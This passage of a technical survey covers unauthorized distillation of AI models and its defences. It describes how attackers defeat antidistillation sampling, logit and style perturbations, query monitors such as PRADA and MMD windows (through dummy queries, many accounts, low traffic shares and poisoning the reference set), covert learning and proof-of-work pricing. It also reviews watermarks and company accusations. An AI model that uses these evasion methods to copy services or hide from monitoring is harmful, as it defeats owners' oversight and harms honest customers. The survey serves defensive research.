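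Stronger settings of the defence also make the teacher less accurate. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, settings that lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 20 percentage points lowered the student's by about 40%, below its level before distillation. Raising the temperature until the teacher became equally inaccurate barely affected the student, so the defence does more than add randomness. But few customers would accept such a loss of accuracy in the teacher. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) think that even a 10% relative loss would probably be too much for a commercial service.

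The defence also leaves visible traces in the output, including irrelevant words and long runs of repeated nonsense. It slows generation because every token requires two extra calculations with the proxy. DOGe, another defence from 2025, avoids that delay by fine-tuning the teacher's last layer in advance to make its outputs hard to imitate. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reports that this fine-tuning reduces the teacher's performance.

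### Attackers who clean up the answers or try again

Savani and colleagues tested their defence on an attacker who queries each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues found that other studies of such defences made much the same assumption. They propose that every test should specify three things about the attacker:

- the query budget, which is the total number of calls to the teacher,
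- the data budget, which is the number of different prompts the attacker has, and
- the interface, which covers what the attacker can send, how the provider processes the answer, and what it returns.

Anything the attacker does on their own computers is free in this framework, since the provider can't control it.

The researchers then repeated the original test of antidistillation sampling with the same models and the same 5,231 GSM8K prompts. They used five settings of λ at which the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems. They compared the student with one that learned from a teacher without the defence:

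| What the attacker does | Queries per prompt, on average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on the answers as they arrive | 1 | At the stronger settings, the student is worse than before distillation |
| Deletes repeated passages | 1 | At every setting, the student is better than before distillation |
| Also retries prompts with wrong answers | 2 or more | Almost full recovery at the three weakest settings |
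| Also supplies the first word of each answer | Up to 4 | Almost full recovery at all five settings |

When queries averaged one per prompt, retrying wrong answers made little difference because each retry meant leaving out another prompt. Most of the improvement came from deleting the repetitions.

Libon and colleagues argue that it is fair to give the attacker a larger query budget, because a defence that makes the teacher less accurate forces honest customers to retry too. They estimated how many attempts a customer would need to get a correct answer and gave the attacker the same number. At the stronger settings, this alone was enough for almost full recovery.

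Supplying the first word helps because it makes the teacher's predictions of the following words more certain, and the defence has less effect where those predictions are certain. Some providers let customers supply the first word and others have removed the option, so the same defence could fail on one service and have some effect on another.

These attacks require the attacker to know which answers are wrong. That is easy with GSM8K, which comes with an answer key, but harder for open-ended requests. The case study also covers only one defence, one type of task and one student model. However, Libon and colleagues describe similar evidence from Allouah and colleagues, who treat distillation as a game between the owner and an adaptive student. Their student estimates how much it can learn from each answer and gives the more useful ones more weight in training. Against this student, antidistillation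 defences were significantly less effective than ordinary tests suggested.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Javaheri and colleagues question another common assumption, that the attacker stops training after distillation. In their experiments, distillation followed by reinforcement learning produced better students than either method alone. Developers of reasoning models usually go on to reinforcement learning, and a capable attacker would probably use both methods too.

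They tested this with antidistillation sampling, using a student with 0.5 billion parameters and a teacher with 1.5 billion. The defence had three settings, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to its normal level. Immediately after distillation, the students of altered teachers were worse than the student of the unaltered one. After reinforcement learning, the gap almost disappeared at the two weaker settings. These students also did better than a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, so the attacker still gained from querying an altered teacher. At the strongest setting, the student remained worse, but the teacher itself also performed very badly.

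The likely reason is that reinforcement learning can improve a student that succeeds only some of the time. Suppose a student of the unaltered teacher solves a problem in 30% of its attempts and a student of the altered teacher in 10%. With eight attempts each, the first has a 94% chance of at least one success and the second has a 57% chance. Both can therefore learn from many problems of this kind, and training makes the successful approach more common. In line with this, the researchers found that distillation mainly increases the number of problems a student can solve given many attempts, while reinforcement learning mainly increases how often it succeeds on the first attempt.

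This way around the defence requires tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and much of programming, so it may not work for tasks without a clear right answer. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computation, although an attacker who already planned to do it wouldn't count this as extra.

### Summaries in place of reasoning

An owner can withhold information instead of giving wrong answers. Several large providers hide their models' reasoning traces and show customers a summary with the final answer. A student model trained directly on these summaries is trained on fewer of the steps that led to the answer.

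To test how well this protects a model, Javaheri and colleagues first used an open model whose full reasoning they could see. They trained one student on the full traces and another on rough reconstructions that a weaker model had written from the summaries and answers. The reconstructions only had to be useful for training, not match the hidden reasoning. After distillation, the student trained on reconstructions did worse. After reinforcement learning, the two students performed essentially the same on the harder mathematics tests, and both did better than a student that had skipped distillation. On the easier GSM8K problems, training on reconstructions sometimes made the student forget more of what it had already learned.

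The researchers found the same pattern with commercial models. For two providers, students trained on summaries did about as well after reinforcement learning as students trained on the full reasoning. The researchers couldn't make this comparison for a third provider because they had no full traces from it. The result may not hold for larger students or other kinds of work, because no student had more than 3 billion parameters and all the tasks were mathematical. The researchers also didn't test the providers' most capable models.

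Javaheri and colleagues argue that the problem is general. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs its steps, and an attacker can use the same steps to train a model to prove theorems. Leaving some out makes the answer less useful to both. Summarizing the model's hidden reasoning still has some value, since it makes the attacker do extra work and can keep passwords and other sensitive text in that reasoning from leaking.

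Withholding answers is more practical when an owner can give up a whole subject. Javaheri and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its model's refusal to answer cybersecurity questions had stopped a rival from distilling its cybersecurity ability. The evidence comes from the company, and the refusals also affect customers with legitimate security work.

### Altering the logits

Some recent defences try to avoid the loss of quality that makes antidistillation sampling impractical. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers services that return logits. It measures what a student can gain from them by the conditional mutual information I(X; Z | Y), where X is the text so far, Z is the list of logits and Y is the correct next token. This is how much the logits reveal about the text once the correct token is known. For example, "bank"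 may be the next word in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans, but the logits for "shore" and "credit" will differ between the two. If the server returned only the correct token, the quantity would be zero and the student would be learning from hard labels.

Their server multiplies the logits by a matrix M before returning them. Training chooses M to minimize

L = L_CE + λ cos(g, g′).

The cross-entropy L_CE keeps the correct token likely. The second term compares g, the gradient that a proxy student gets from the original logits, with g′, the gradient it gets from the altered ones. Making the cosine between them small turns the student's training away from the direction the original logits would give, which is the idea behind prediction poisoning. In one run, the angle between the two gradients settled at about 102 degrees.

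The paper proves that multiplying the logits by M can't increase the conditional mutual information. This doesn't guarantee a reduction, because the information stays exactly the same if M is invertible. M is the identity matrix plus a matrix of rank 32, and such a sum is almost always invertible. The defence therefore mainly disguises the information. An attacker who worked out M could recover the original logits, though working out M would be difficult without any original logits for comparison.

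The experiments trained students on a mixture of correct answers and the teacher's logits. These are some of the accuracies with the standard distillation loss:

| Student and test | Correct answers only | With original logits | With altered logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 49.40% | 50.80% | 44.00% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 58.83% | 62.85% | 58.53% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 46.85% | 46.25% | 42.91% |
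| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 31.33% | 32.97% | 28.96% |

On MATH-500, the teacher's score fell 3.4 percentage points, from 53.8% to 50.4%, while the Qwen student's score fell 6.8 points. This is a better trade-off than antidistillation sampling offers at its stronger settings. But an attacker who has the correct answers can stop using the logits. The Qwen student would then score 49.40%, only 1.4 points less than with an unprotected teacher.

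Fang and colleagues tested four standard distillation methods and varied the weight that the student gave to the logits. They didn't test an attacker who tries to undo the matrix, retrains with reinforcement learning or ignores the logits after noticing the damage. The defence depends partly on guessing which model the attacker will use as the student. On GSM8K, it reduced accuracy by an average of 8.8 points for student models that had served as proxies and by 4.5 points for others. It isn't designed to stop an attacker who trains on the teacher's text, which stays fluent and mostly correct.

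### Altering the style

Ngo and Chattopadhyay's defence alters the text but tries to keep the answers correct and natural. It builds on evidence that much of what a student gains from a teacher's reasoning comes from copying its style. The server therefore changes the style of the reasoning by writing informal notes, adding an irrelevant digression, following a wrong approach before correcting itself, or using dense technical jargon. The style varies between requests so that the attacker can't easily identify and remove a single pattern.

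To create a style, the owner collects pairs of ordinary and styled answers to the same questions and averages the difference between the model's internal activations for the two. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a steering vector v. While the model writes, the server replaces the activations x at a chosen layer with

x + α‖x‖v,

where α controls the strength. This needs no proxy student and adds very little computation.

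With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model as the teacher, a mixture of the four styles reduced three students' accuracy on GSM8K by 9% to more than 11%. A stronger student, Qwen3-8B, lost only 6–7% on GSM8K and on harder mathematics problems. The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice questions. Digressions alone reduced one student's GSM8K accuracy by up to 32%, although the teacher was more accurate on those problems with digressions than with any other style. The teacher therefore doesn't always have to be less accurate for the student to be harmed.

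Ngo and Chattopadhyay also tested attackers who rewrite the answers before training. A program that changes words and reorders sentences didn't remove the effect, but a capable language model did when told to keep the facts and steps, drop anything irrelevant and use a plain tone. After this rewriting, the answers that had contained digressions, wrong approaches or jargon became easier for students to learn from, apparently because they were longer and more detailed. The researchers accept that the defence offers limited protection from an attacker who will pay for such rewriting.

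Their server sends altered answers only to users whom a detector has identified as attackers. Other customers get unaltered answers, but the defense depends on the detector. The researchers assumed they had such a detector and simulated its failures by altering only some of the answers used to train the students. The students' accuracy fell markedly when at least 75% of the answers were altered. At 50% or less, they were about as accurate as students trained on unaltered answers, so the detector would have to catch well over half of an attacker's queries for the defense to work.

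## When the learner must avoid detection and pay per query

An active learner saves queries by asking about inputs close to the student's decision boundary, but ordinary customers rarely send many such inputs in a row. In the threshold example, binary search might query 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125. Each step is half as long as the last, which would rarely happen by chance. A passive learner's 1,000 random inputs look just like an ordinary customer's traffic.

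Without monitoring, the learner minimizes the number of queries q subject to Err(f̂) ≤ ε. If the owner monitors queries, the learner must also keep Pr[alarm] ≤ β, where β is the risk of detection it accepts. Its queries must therefore resemble normal use as well as train the student. Suppose the learner hides each of its 10 binary-search queries among 19 dummy queries. It then makes 200 queries in total, so its advantage over passive learning falls from a factor of 100 to a factor of 5.

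A learner faces no such constraint when the model's owner consents. Engineers who distil their own company's model can send it any sequence of strange inputs, and they pay only for the computing. They also know what the student was trained on, so nobody has to work out the student's origin later.

### Distances between one client's queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, proposed an early detector that looks at how a client's queries relate to one another instead of judging each query separately. It works as follows:

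1. For each new query, the server measures the distance to the closest of the client's stored earlier queries that the teacher put in the same class.
2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards any that are over three standard deviations from the mean.
3. It computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W, which is close to 1 when the remaining distances fit a normal distribution.
4. It raises an alarm if W is below a threshold δ.

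The distance between two random points in a bounded space is almost normally distributed, and the researchers expected distances between ordinary queries to follow a similar pattern. An attack such as JBDA, which moves each image by a fixed step, repeatedly produces the same few distances.

They tested the detector on classifiers of handwritten digits and traffic signs. The table gives the number of queries each attacker made before the alarm:

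| Attack | Digits, δ = 0.96 | Signs, δ = 0.87 | Signs, δ = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBDA | 120 | 430 | 430 |
| Similar attack with larger steps | 130 | Missed | 440 |
| Line search near the boundary | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 |

The detectors raised no false alarms at thresholds of 0.96 for digits and 0.87 for signs. Raising the sign threshold to 0.94 caught every attack, but it also caused many false alarms about a simulated car that photographed the same sign repeatedly as it approached. The right threshold therefore depends on how customers use the model.

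JBDA begins with real pictures, and PRADA raised the alarm almost as soon as the attacker switched to altered ones. PRADA is much less useful when no such switch occurs. According to *D-ADD*, PRADA's assumption suits attacks that mix pictures from the training distribution with synthetic ones, but Knockoff Nets sends only natural photographs. PRADA also flagged none of the 300,000 fully synthetic digit pictures that Yuan, Ding and colleagues generated for *ES Attack* (2020).

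An attacker can also add dummy queries to make the distances look normal. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take three to ten dummy queries for every useful one. JBDA on digits would need 14,274 dummy queries to hide 1,600 useful ones. The true number could be higher, because they chose suitable distances without constructing pictures to match, and several simple ways of constructing such pictures failed.

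An attacker can avoid detection more easily by using many accounts. The detector runs its test only after it has more than 100 distances from one client, so an attacker who split those 1,600 queries evenly among 16 accounts would never trigger it. An owner can respond by analysing accounts together, and Libon and colleagues report that language-model providers already monitor for coordinated activity as a defence.

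### Windows of language-model traffic

PRADA doesn't work well on text. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) applied PRADA's original procedure to language-model queries. It raised alarms for 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of attackers.

Their own detector examines a window of 1,500 queries, which can come from one account or many. A sentence encoder turns each query into a vector, and the detector compares the vectors with those of past normal traffic. It uses the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

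MMD² = (average similarity within the normal batch) + (average similarity within the window) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

If both batches come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the averages are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.25, the result is 0.30. To set the alarm threshold, the owner compares many pairs of normal batches and takes the 95th percentile of the results, which requires no examples of attacks.

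The researchers tested 14 pairings of an attack with a type of normal traffic:

| Attacker's share of the window | Windows that triggered an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

Detection falls quickly at low shares because, if attackers send a fraction ρ of the queries, the expected MMD² is ρ² times its value for pure attack traffic, or 1/400 of that value at a 5% share. Random variation in the score is roughly inversely proportional to window size, so if attackers halve their share, the owner needs a window about four times as large to detect them as reliably. In a test on five of the pairings, detection at a 5% share rose from 1.2% with windows of 100 queries to 74.4% with windows of 1,500.

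This makes a careful attacker on a large service hard to detect in pooled traffic. Someone who sends 100,000 of a service's 100 million daily queries has a 0.1% share, which reduces the signal to a millionth of its full strength. The owner would first have to group the suspicious accounts. A service with 15 million queries a day would also have 10,000 windows and about 30 false alarms daily.

The attacks were probably easier to detect in these tests than they would be on a general chatbot. In many of the pairings, normal traffic came from one narrow task, such as classifying film reviews, while the attackers sent text derived from Wikipedia. A chatbot's customers already send varied text, so the same attack would stand out less.

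Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who chose queries that resembled normal traffic, using a classifier of film reviews as the teacher:

| Attacker's choice of queries | Detection at a 5% share | Student's accuracy | Agreement with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 84% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| Penalty for raising the MMD | 70% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Queries closest to normal traffic | 78% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

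The attackers lost about 9 points of accuracy for a modest reduction in detection, and at shares of 10% or more the detector still caught them every time. This is direct evidence that making queries less conspicuous also makes them less informative. However, these attackers had to choose from text written for other purposes. An attacker with many genuine film reviews could send those, which would be both inconspicuous and informative.

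Slow attackers can also corrupt the record of normal traffic that the detector uses as its reference. When attackers sent 5% of the reference queries, the detector raised false alarms for 62.7% of normal windows and caught only 0.3% of the windows in which attackers also sent 5% of the queries.

Some detectors score what a customer seems to be doing over a whole session. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes a trap for extraction attacks that activates when a suspicion score exceeds 0.6. In tests with medical questions, an attacker's average score was 0.86. Among simulated legitimate users, the hardest to distinguish from attackers were people preparing for an exam who asked for one definition after another. Their 95th-percentile score was 0.57, just below the threshold.

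### Queries that provably hide their purpose

Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, asked whether a learner can hide what it is learning from someone who sees every query and answer. One of their examples is a biologist who must run her experiments in public but wants nobody else to learn from them. Their definition has two main conditions:

- **Completeness:** With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner outputs a model whose error is within ε of the lowest error in its chosen class of models.
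- **Privacy:** A simulator that has only random labelled examples can produce fake records of queries and answers, and no observer can distinguish these from real records. The simulator doesn't know which class of models the learner chose. Both the simulator and the observer must run in polynomial time.

An observer therefore learns no more from the learner's queries than from random examples. The definition is useful only for functions that are hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn from chosen queries. If random examples were enough, the observer could learn the function too.

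The proofs assume that the Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) problem is hard. A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits at certain hidden positions in a string are 1. Given enough random strings with correct outputs, a learner can find the hidden positions by solving linear equations. If a small fraction of the outputs are wrong, no known algorithm can do this in polynomial time.

The learner uses the same problem to disguise its queries. Suppose the hidden function is the parity of bits 1 and 3, and the learner wants its value at 1000:

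1. The learner queries two random strings, 0110 and 1101, and gets the answer 1 for each.
2. It adds them bit by bit, where 1 + 1 = 0, to get 1011. Since parities add in the same way, the function's value at 1011 must be 1 + 1 = 0.
3. It flips a random bit, here the second, which gives the mask 1111.
4. It adds the mask to 1000 and sends the result, 0111. The answer is 1.
5. It subtracts the 0 from step 2 and concludes that the value at 1000 is 1, which is correct.

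The flipped bit did no harm because the function ignores bit 2. Flipping bit 1 or 3 would have given the wrong value, but with few flips the result is right more often than not, and the learner can repeat the process with new masks. An observer sees only 0110, 1101 and 0111. With four bits, the observer could try every mask. With many more bits, telling masked queries from random strings would require solving LPN. In the theorem, the teacher's answers are also occasionally wrong, because otherwise the observer could find the parity by solving linear equations.

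Canetti and Karchmer proved that covert learners exist for these problems, where inputs are strings of n bits:

| What the learner finds | Assumption |
|---|---|
| A sparse hidden parity, from answers that are wrong about once in √n times | LPN is hard even with this little noise |
| The parities of at most about log n bits that correlate noticeably with a function | Standard LPN is hard even for algorithms with subexponential running time |
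| A model about as accurate as the best decision tree of polynomial size | The same |

For the problems in the last two rows, random examples have inputs drawn uniformly from all n-bit strings. The paper also gives versions that detect altered answers by mixing masked learning queries with test queries whose answers the learner can check. An intermediary can't tell the two kinds apart. But the learner must start with some trustworthy examples, which an attacker may be unable to get if the intermediary owns the teacher.

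In *Locally Covert Learning*, Holmgren and Jawale (2023) studied a learner that divides its queries among several servers. According to *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025), this setting needs no assumption about hard computational problems. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of servers. The result would help an attacker with several accounts only if different people watched the accounts and didn't pool what they saw.

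### What a query monitor can't guarantee

"Observational" defences try to detect extraction from the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it stops every client who is extracting the model. In 2023, Karchmer used covert learning to prove that, if the subexponential LPN assumption holds, no efficient observational defence for decision trees of polynomial size can be sound and also meet a basic form of completeness.

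The privacy condition means that no efficient program can distinguish a covert learner's queries from those of honest clients who send random inputs. An efficient monitor that accepts the honest clients must therefore accept the covert learner too. If it could reliably block only covert learners, it would be solving a problem that is assumed to be hard. The attacker doesn't need to know how the monitor works or adapt to it.

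Neither the definition nor the theorem covers deep neural networks, and nobody in this line of work has shown how to learn an image classifier or a language model covertly. The queries look like uniformly random bits, whereas honest customers of an image classifier send photographs, so a monitor could reject all random-looking inputs without inconveniencing many customers. Karchmer extended the attack to some other input distributions, but only for functions that depend on about log n of the input bits. The theorem concerns defences that study queries, so it doesn't rule out detection through payment details or links between accounts.

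For neural networks, a simpler argument that needs no cryptography is more relevant. An attacker who has enough in-distribution inputs can send them in random order. If honest customers do the same, the two query distributions are identical, and no monitor can tell them apart, however much computation it uses. Oliynyk and colleagues showed that random in-distribution pictures can produce an accurate student, so this attacker need not give up much. A monitor mainly hinders attackers who lack such data or who choose unusual queries so that they need fewer.

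### Puzzles that cost more for revealing queries

An owner who can't identify attackers can raise the price of every query. This makes other sources of labels more attractive to the attacker, but honest customers face the same increase. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes that the server make each client solve a puzzle before receiving an answer. The puzzles take more computing time for clients whose queries seem to reveal more information.

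A hash function scrambles its input into a fixed number of bits. The client has to find an ending for a given string that makes the hash of the whole string start with k zeros. This takes 2^k attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work, while the server can check a solution with one calculation.

To set k, the owner trains 50 or 250 models on separate parts of the private data and has them vote on each query. If they disagree, the query has a high privacy cost, meaning that its answer may reveal more about the training data. The server compares the client's total privacy cost with the total expected for an ordinary client who has made the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the difference.

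These are some of the results for CIFAR-10, with times in seconds:

| Client | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer, CIFAR-10 pictures | 9,000 | 148 | 182 | 65.7% |
| MixMatch, CIFAR-10 pictures | 8,000 | 132 | 163 | 91.7% |
| Knockoff Nets, CIFAR-100 pictures | 30,000 | 494 | 86,185 | 87.8% |
| DFME, generated pictures | 20 million | 322,000 | 2.95 million | 87.2% |

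The ordinary customer waited 23% longer, compared with 14% for digits and 3% for house numbers. Knockoff Nets took 174 times as long. DFME took only nine times as long, because its 20 million queries were already slow. Dziedzic and colleagues summarize the slowdown for attackers as up to 100-fold, but their figures for Knockoff Nets on digits work out to 289-fold.

MixMatch, the semi-supervised method, produced the best student and took only 24% longer. It sends real CIFAR-10 pictures, so its privacy cost per query is the same as an ordinary customer's. Even the 174-fold slowdown amounts to about 24 hours of computing, a small expense for anyone who wants a commercially valuable model. An owner could set harder puzzles, but customers with unusual pictures would have to solve them too. The experiments didn't measure this burden, because every ordinary customer sent in-distribution pictures.

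A client's total also resets with each new account. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest pricing each query separately to remove the advantage of opening new accounts, but leave testing this to future work.

### Evidence in the finished student

If monitoring and pricing fail, an owner can check the finished student for signs of copying. Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues proposed in 2021, tests whether a suspect model contains knowledge of the owner's private training data. A student has no direct access to that data, but it can acquire some of this knowledge from the teacher's answers.

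A watermark is a secret pattern that the owner puts into the model or its answers. For example, the owner can train the teacher to give odd labels to a few secret inputs, but a student may never learn this pattern if the attacker doesn't query anything like those inputs. For language models, the owner can instead put a weak statistical pattern into all the text the model generates, so that any student trained on that text has some chance of learning the pattern.

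For example, suppose a secret key marks half of the possible next tokens at each position, and the server chooses marked tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A student trained on the text might then choose marked tokens 52% of the time instead of 50%. That difference would be too small to detect in 100 tokens, but in 10,000 it would be four standard deviations above what chance predicts. If the tokens are independent, a result that high happens by luck only about once in 30,000 tests.

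Ordinary text is fairly predictable, so an unrelated model could prefer a watermark's marked tokens simply because the key happens to favour common phrases. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a black-box test for distilled language models that corrects for this. With a p-value threshold of α, the test should falsely accuse a fraction α of innocent models. The observed rates matched this for 100 keys and 65 combinations of innocent model and sampling temperature. But 65 combinations can't confirm that a particular key has an error rate far below 1 in 65, or 1.5%, and a company facing a legal claim would want a much lower rate. The test could also miss many real copies even if it rarely accuses innocent models.

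Other tests need no watermark. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) ranks candidate teachers and then tests whether the margin for the best one is large enough to indicate distillation. It compares the margin with a threshold calibrated in advance rather than with zero, because with about 200 test items even a negligible margin can be statistically significant for a model that wasn't distilled. It also uses a stricter significance level when there are more candidate teachers.

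*Poster* (2026), a preliminary study, compares the suspect with two groups of models that the owner trains, one on the teacher's answers and the other on independent reference answers to the same questions. For each question, the owner measures the log-likelihood that the suspect gives to the teacher's answer and calculates how much better this value fits the first group than the second.

Suppose the distilled models average −40 on one answer and the independent models −50, both with a standard deviation of 10. A suspect with −42 contributes [(−42 + 50)² − (−42 + 40)²]/(2 × 10²) = 0.3 in favour of distillation. This is weak evidence, but 100 similar answers would add up to 30. In the experiments, the totals for distilled and independent models didn't overlap. However, the distilled models had trained on a random half of the test questions. The method also requires the suspect's probabilities,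 which many services don't provide.

It is harder to tell which examples a student trained on. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a method with an AUC of 0.855 on one dataset, meaning that it scored a random training example above a random unused one 85.5% of the time. Existing methods had AUCs of 0.44 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

All these tests require access to the suspect model. As Dziedzic and colleagues point out, the tests can't help if the attacker keeps the copy secret or uses it only to prepare attacks on the original. A positive result also doesn't identify who queried the teacher. A developer might have trained the student on a public collection of the teacher's answers without querying the teacher.

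## Distillation without permission in large language models

Since early 2025, companies and governments have argued about model copying mainly where it involves commercial language models, and they usually call it distillation rather than extraction. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described distillation as prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another. Kim and Rush used the same text-only approach for translation.

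### Definitions of adversarial distillation

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, a post from 30 September 2026, applies the term to anyone who systematically, and without authorization, draws on a model's answers or reasoning in order to train, copy or improve a second model. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, treats distillation as authorized when it happens inside one company or when an open model's licence permits it. It describes adversarial distillation as "often" covert and "often" in breach of the developer's terms, which covers typical cases but doesn't settle whether unusual ones count as adversarial.

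CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, uses a much narrower definition. The distiller must gain unauthorized access to US systems and be developing models for a foreign adversary or a company under its jurisdiction. An American company that broke OpenAI's terms to train a rival model would meet OpenAI's definition but not this one. Elon Musk's company xAI may be such a case. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that xAI has distilled from OpenAI, and he quotes court testimony in which Musk, asked about this, began by saying that AI companies generally distil.

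In older machine-learning papers, "adversarial distillation" meant either training a student against a discriminator, as Ye, Dong and colleagues did, or training a student to resist adversarial examples. Neither meaning concerns consent, because an owner could use either method on its own model. The old and new meanings can overlap, since the Frontier Model Forum lists discriminator training among the methods that unauthorized distillers use.

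### The same training under different conditions

When a student trains on a saved answer, it minimizes

−Σ ln q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)),

where x is the prompt, y_t is the teacher's token at position t, and q is the student's probability for that token. Permission appears nowhere in this formula. If two learners have the same prompts, answers, starting parameters and settings, they train the same student, apart from random variation, even if only one of them has the owner's consent.

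The contract can be the only difference between permitted and unpermitted distillation. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI's services agreement generally bars customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. But CNAS notes that OpenAI also offers business customers tools for distilling its models. A retailer could have permission to fine-tune a small model on OpenAI's answers, while a rival laboratory that ran the same code on the same answers would be in breach. Toner points out that the alleged offence is contractual, and that the US companies themselves determined that their terms had been broken.

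Without the model owner's consent, the learner also has less access, and usually gets only text and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. Some outsiders can't open an account at all. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that the company doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, so laboratories there buy access from resellers. One such reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Those requests hide the learner's queries as dummy queries would, but the other customers pay for them.

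According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), US security agencies advise AI companies to vary their answers to suspected distillers, limit the depth of the reasoning, introduce stylistic inconsistencies, or send the requests to a weaker model without saying so. These are forms of output perturbation, and they carry the same risk for honest customers suspected by mistake. The agencies also report that distillers check the quality of answers to detect whether a provider has altered them. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives that make distillation attractive.

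OpenAI's definition is broader than the usual meaning of knowledge distillation, because a teacher can help "improve" a student that never trains on the teacher's text. CNAS describes four uses of a teacher: writing synthetic training data, supplying reasoning traces, cleaning existing data, and grading a student's work. Suppose a student writes eight solutions to a programming problem, the teacher scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the best ones more likely. Because the student learns only from the scores, this is closer to active learning with a machine labeller than to copying the teacher's probabilities. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used Claude as a grader in this way.

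### Cases that strain the definition

A company can train on a model's answers without querying it. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese company SenseTime used Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), foreign buyers have obtained logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. Buying logs alone isn't model extraction, which requires querying the model, and query monitoring couldn't detect the purchase. Bulk buying is systematic, so OpenAI's definition may apply, but whether the use is unauthorized depends on the contracts between the provider, its customers and the vendors. CNAS's definition is harder to apply because the original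 accounts may have been genuine.

People post chatbot answers in forums, articles and code, so a developer who trains on a large share of the public internet will include some of them by accident. This use isn't systematic, even if the model's owner objects to it. Another developer might deliberately search the web for one model's answers and build a training set from them, possibly using some of the same pages. The two cases differ in the developer's intent and in how much of the data comes from that model, both of which are hard for an outsider to observe.

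The licence usually determines whether distilling an open-weight teacher, whose parameters anyone can download, is authorized. By the Forum's standard, students of R1 are authorized because DeepSeek permits distillation of R1. A joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled. But OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b with open weights under a permissive licence, so by the same standard, training on its outputs would normally count as authorized distillation.

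CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can distil from that developer's model. If this intermediate model has a permissive licence, the later developers have its owner's consent but not the American company's. They may not know that the American model was involved.

The hardest case is when a company passes its own customers' requests to someone else's model. Free Press Journal reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and presented Claude's answers as those of its own chatbot, Kimi. This would be unauthorized resale, but it becomes distillation only if Moonshot trains a model on the answers, so the number of forwarded requests isn't the number of training examples. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek kept some of the forwarded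 conversations, extracted Claude's reasoning from them and used it for training.

Relaying also gives the learner realistic inputs, which attackers often lack. The queries look like normal use because they come from customers using a chatbot normally. A company that keeps only the most useful conversations selects data much as a stream-based active learner does, except that it has already paid for every answer.

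### What the companies and agencies claim

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations on 23 February 2026. It said that three laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had together generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Later claims appear in press reports, with CyberScoop giving the figures for Alibaba. The accusations for which the companies gave numbers include:

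| Accuser and date | Accused | Alleged activity |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks, through 25,000 accounts |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot | Over 23 million exchanges from May to July |
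| Anthropic, September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million relayed requests in 14 days |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A group including people linked to Moonshot | 16,000 attempts to extract reasoning, by over 4,000 users, mostly in two days |

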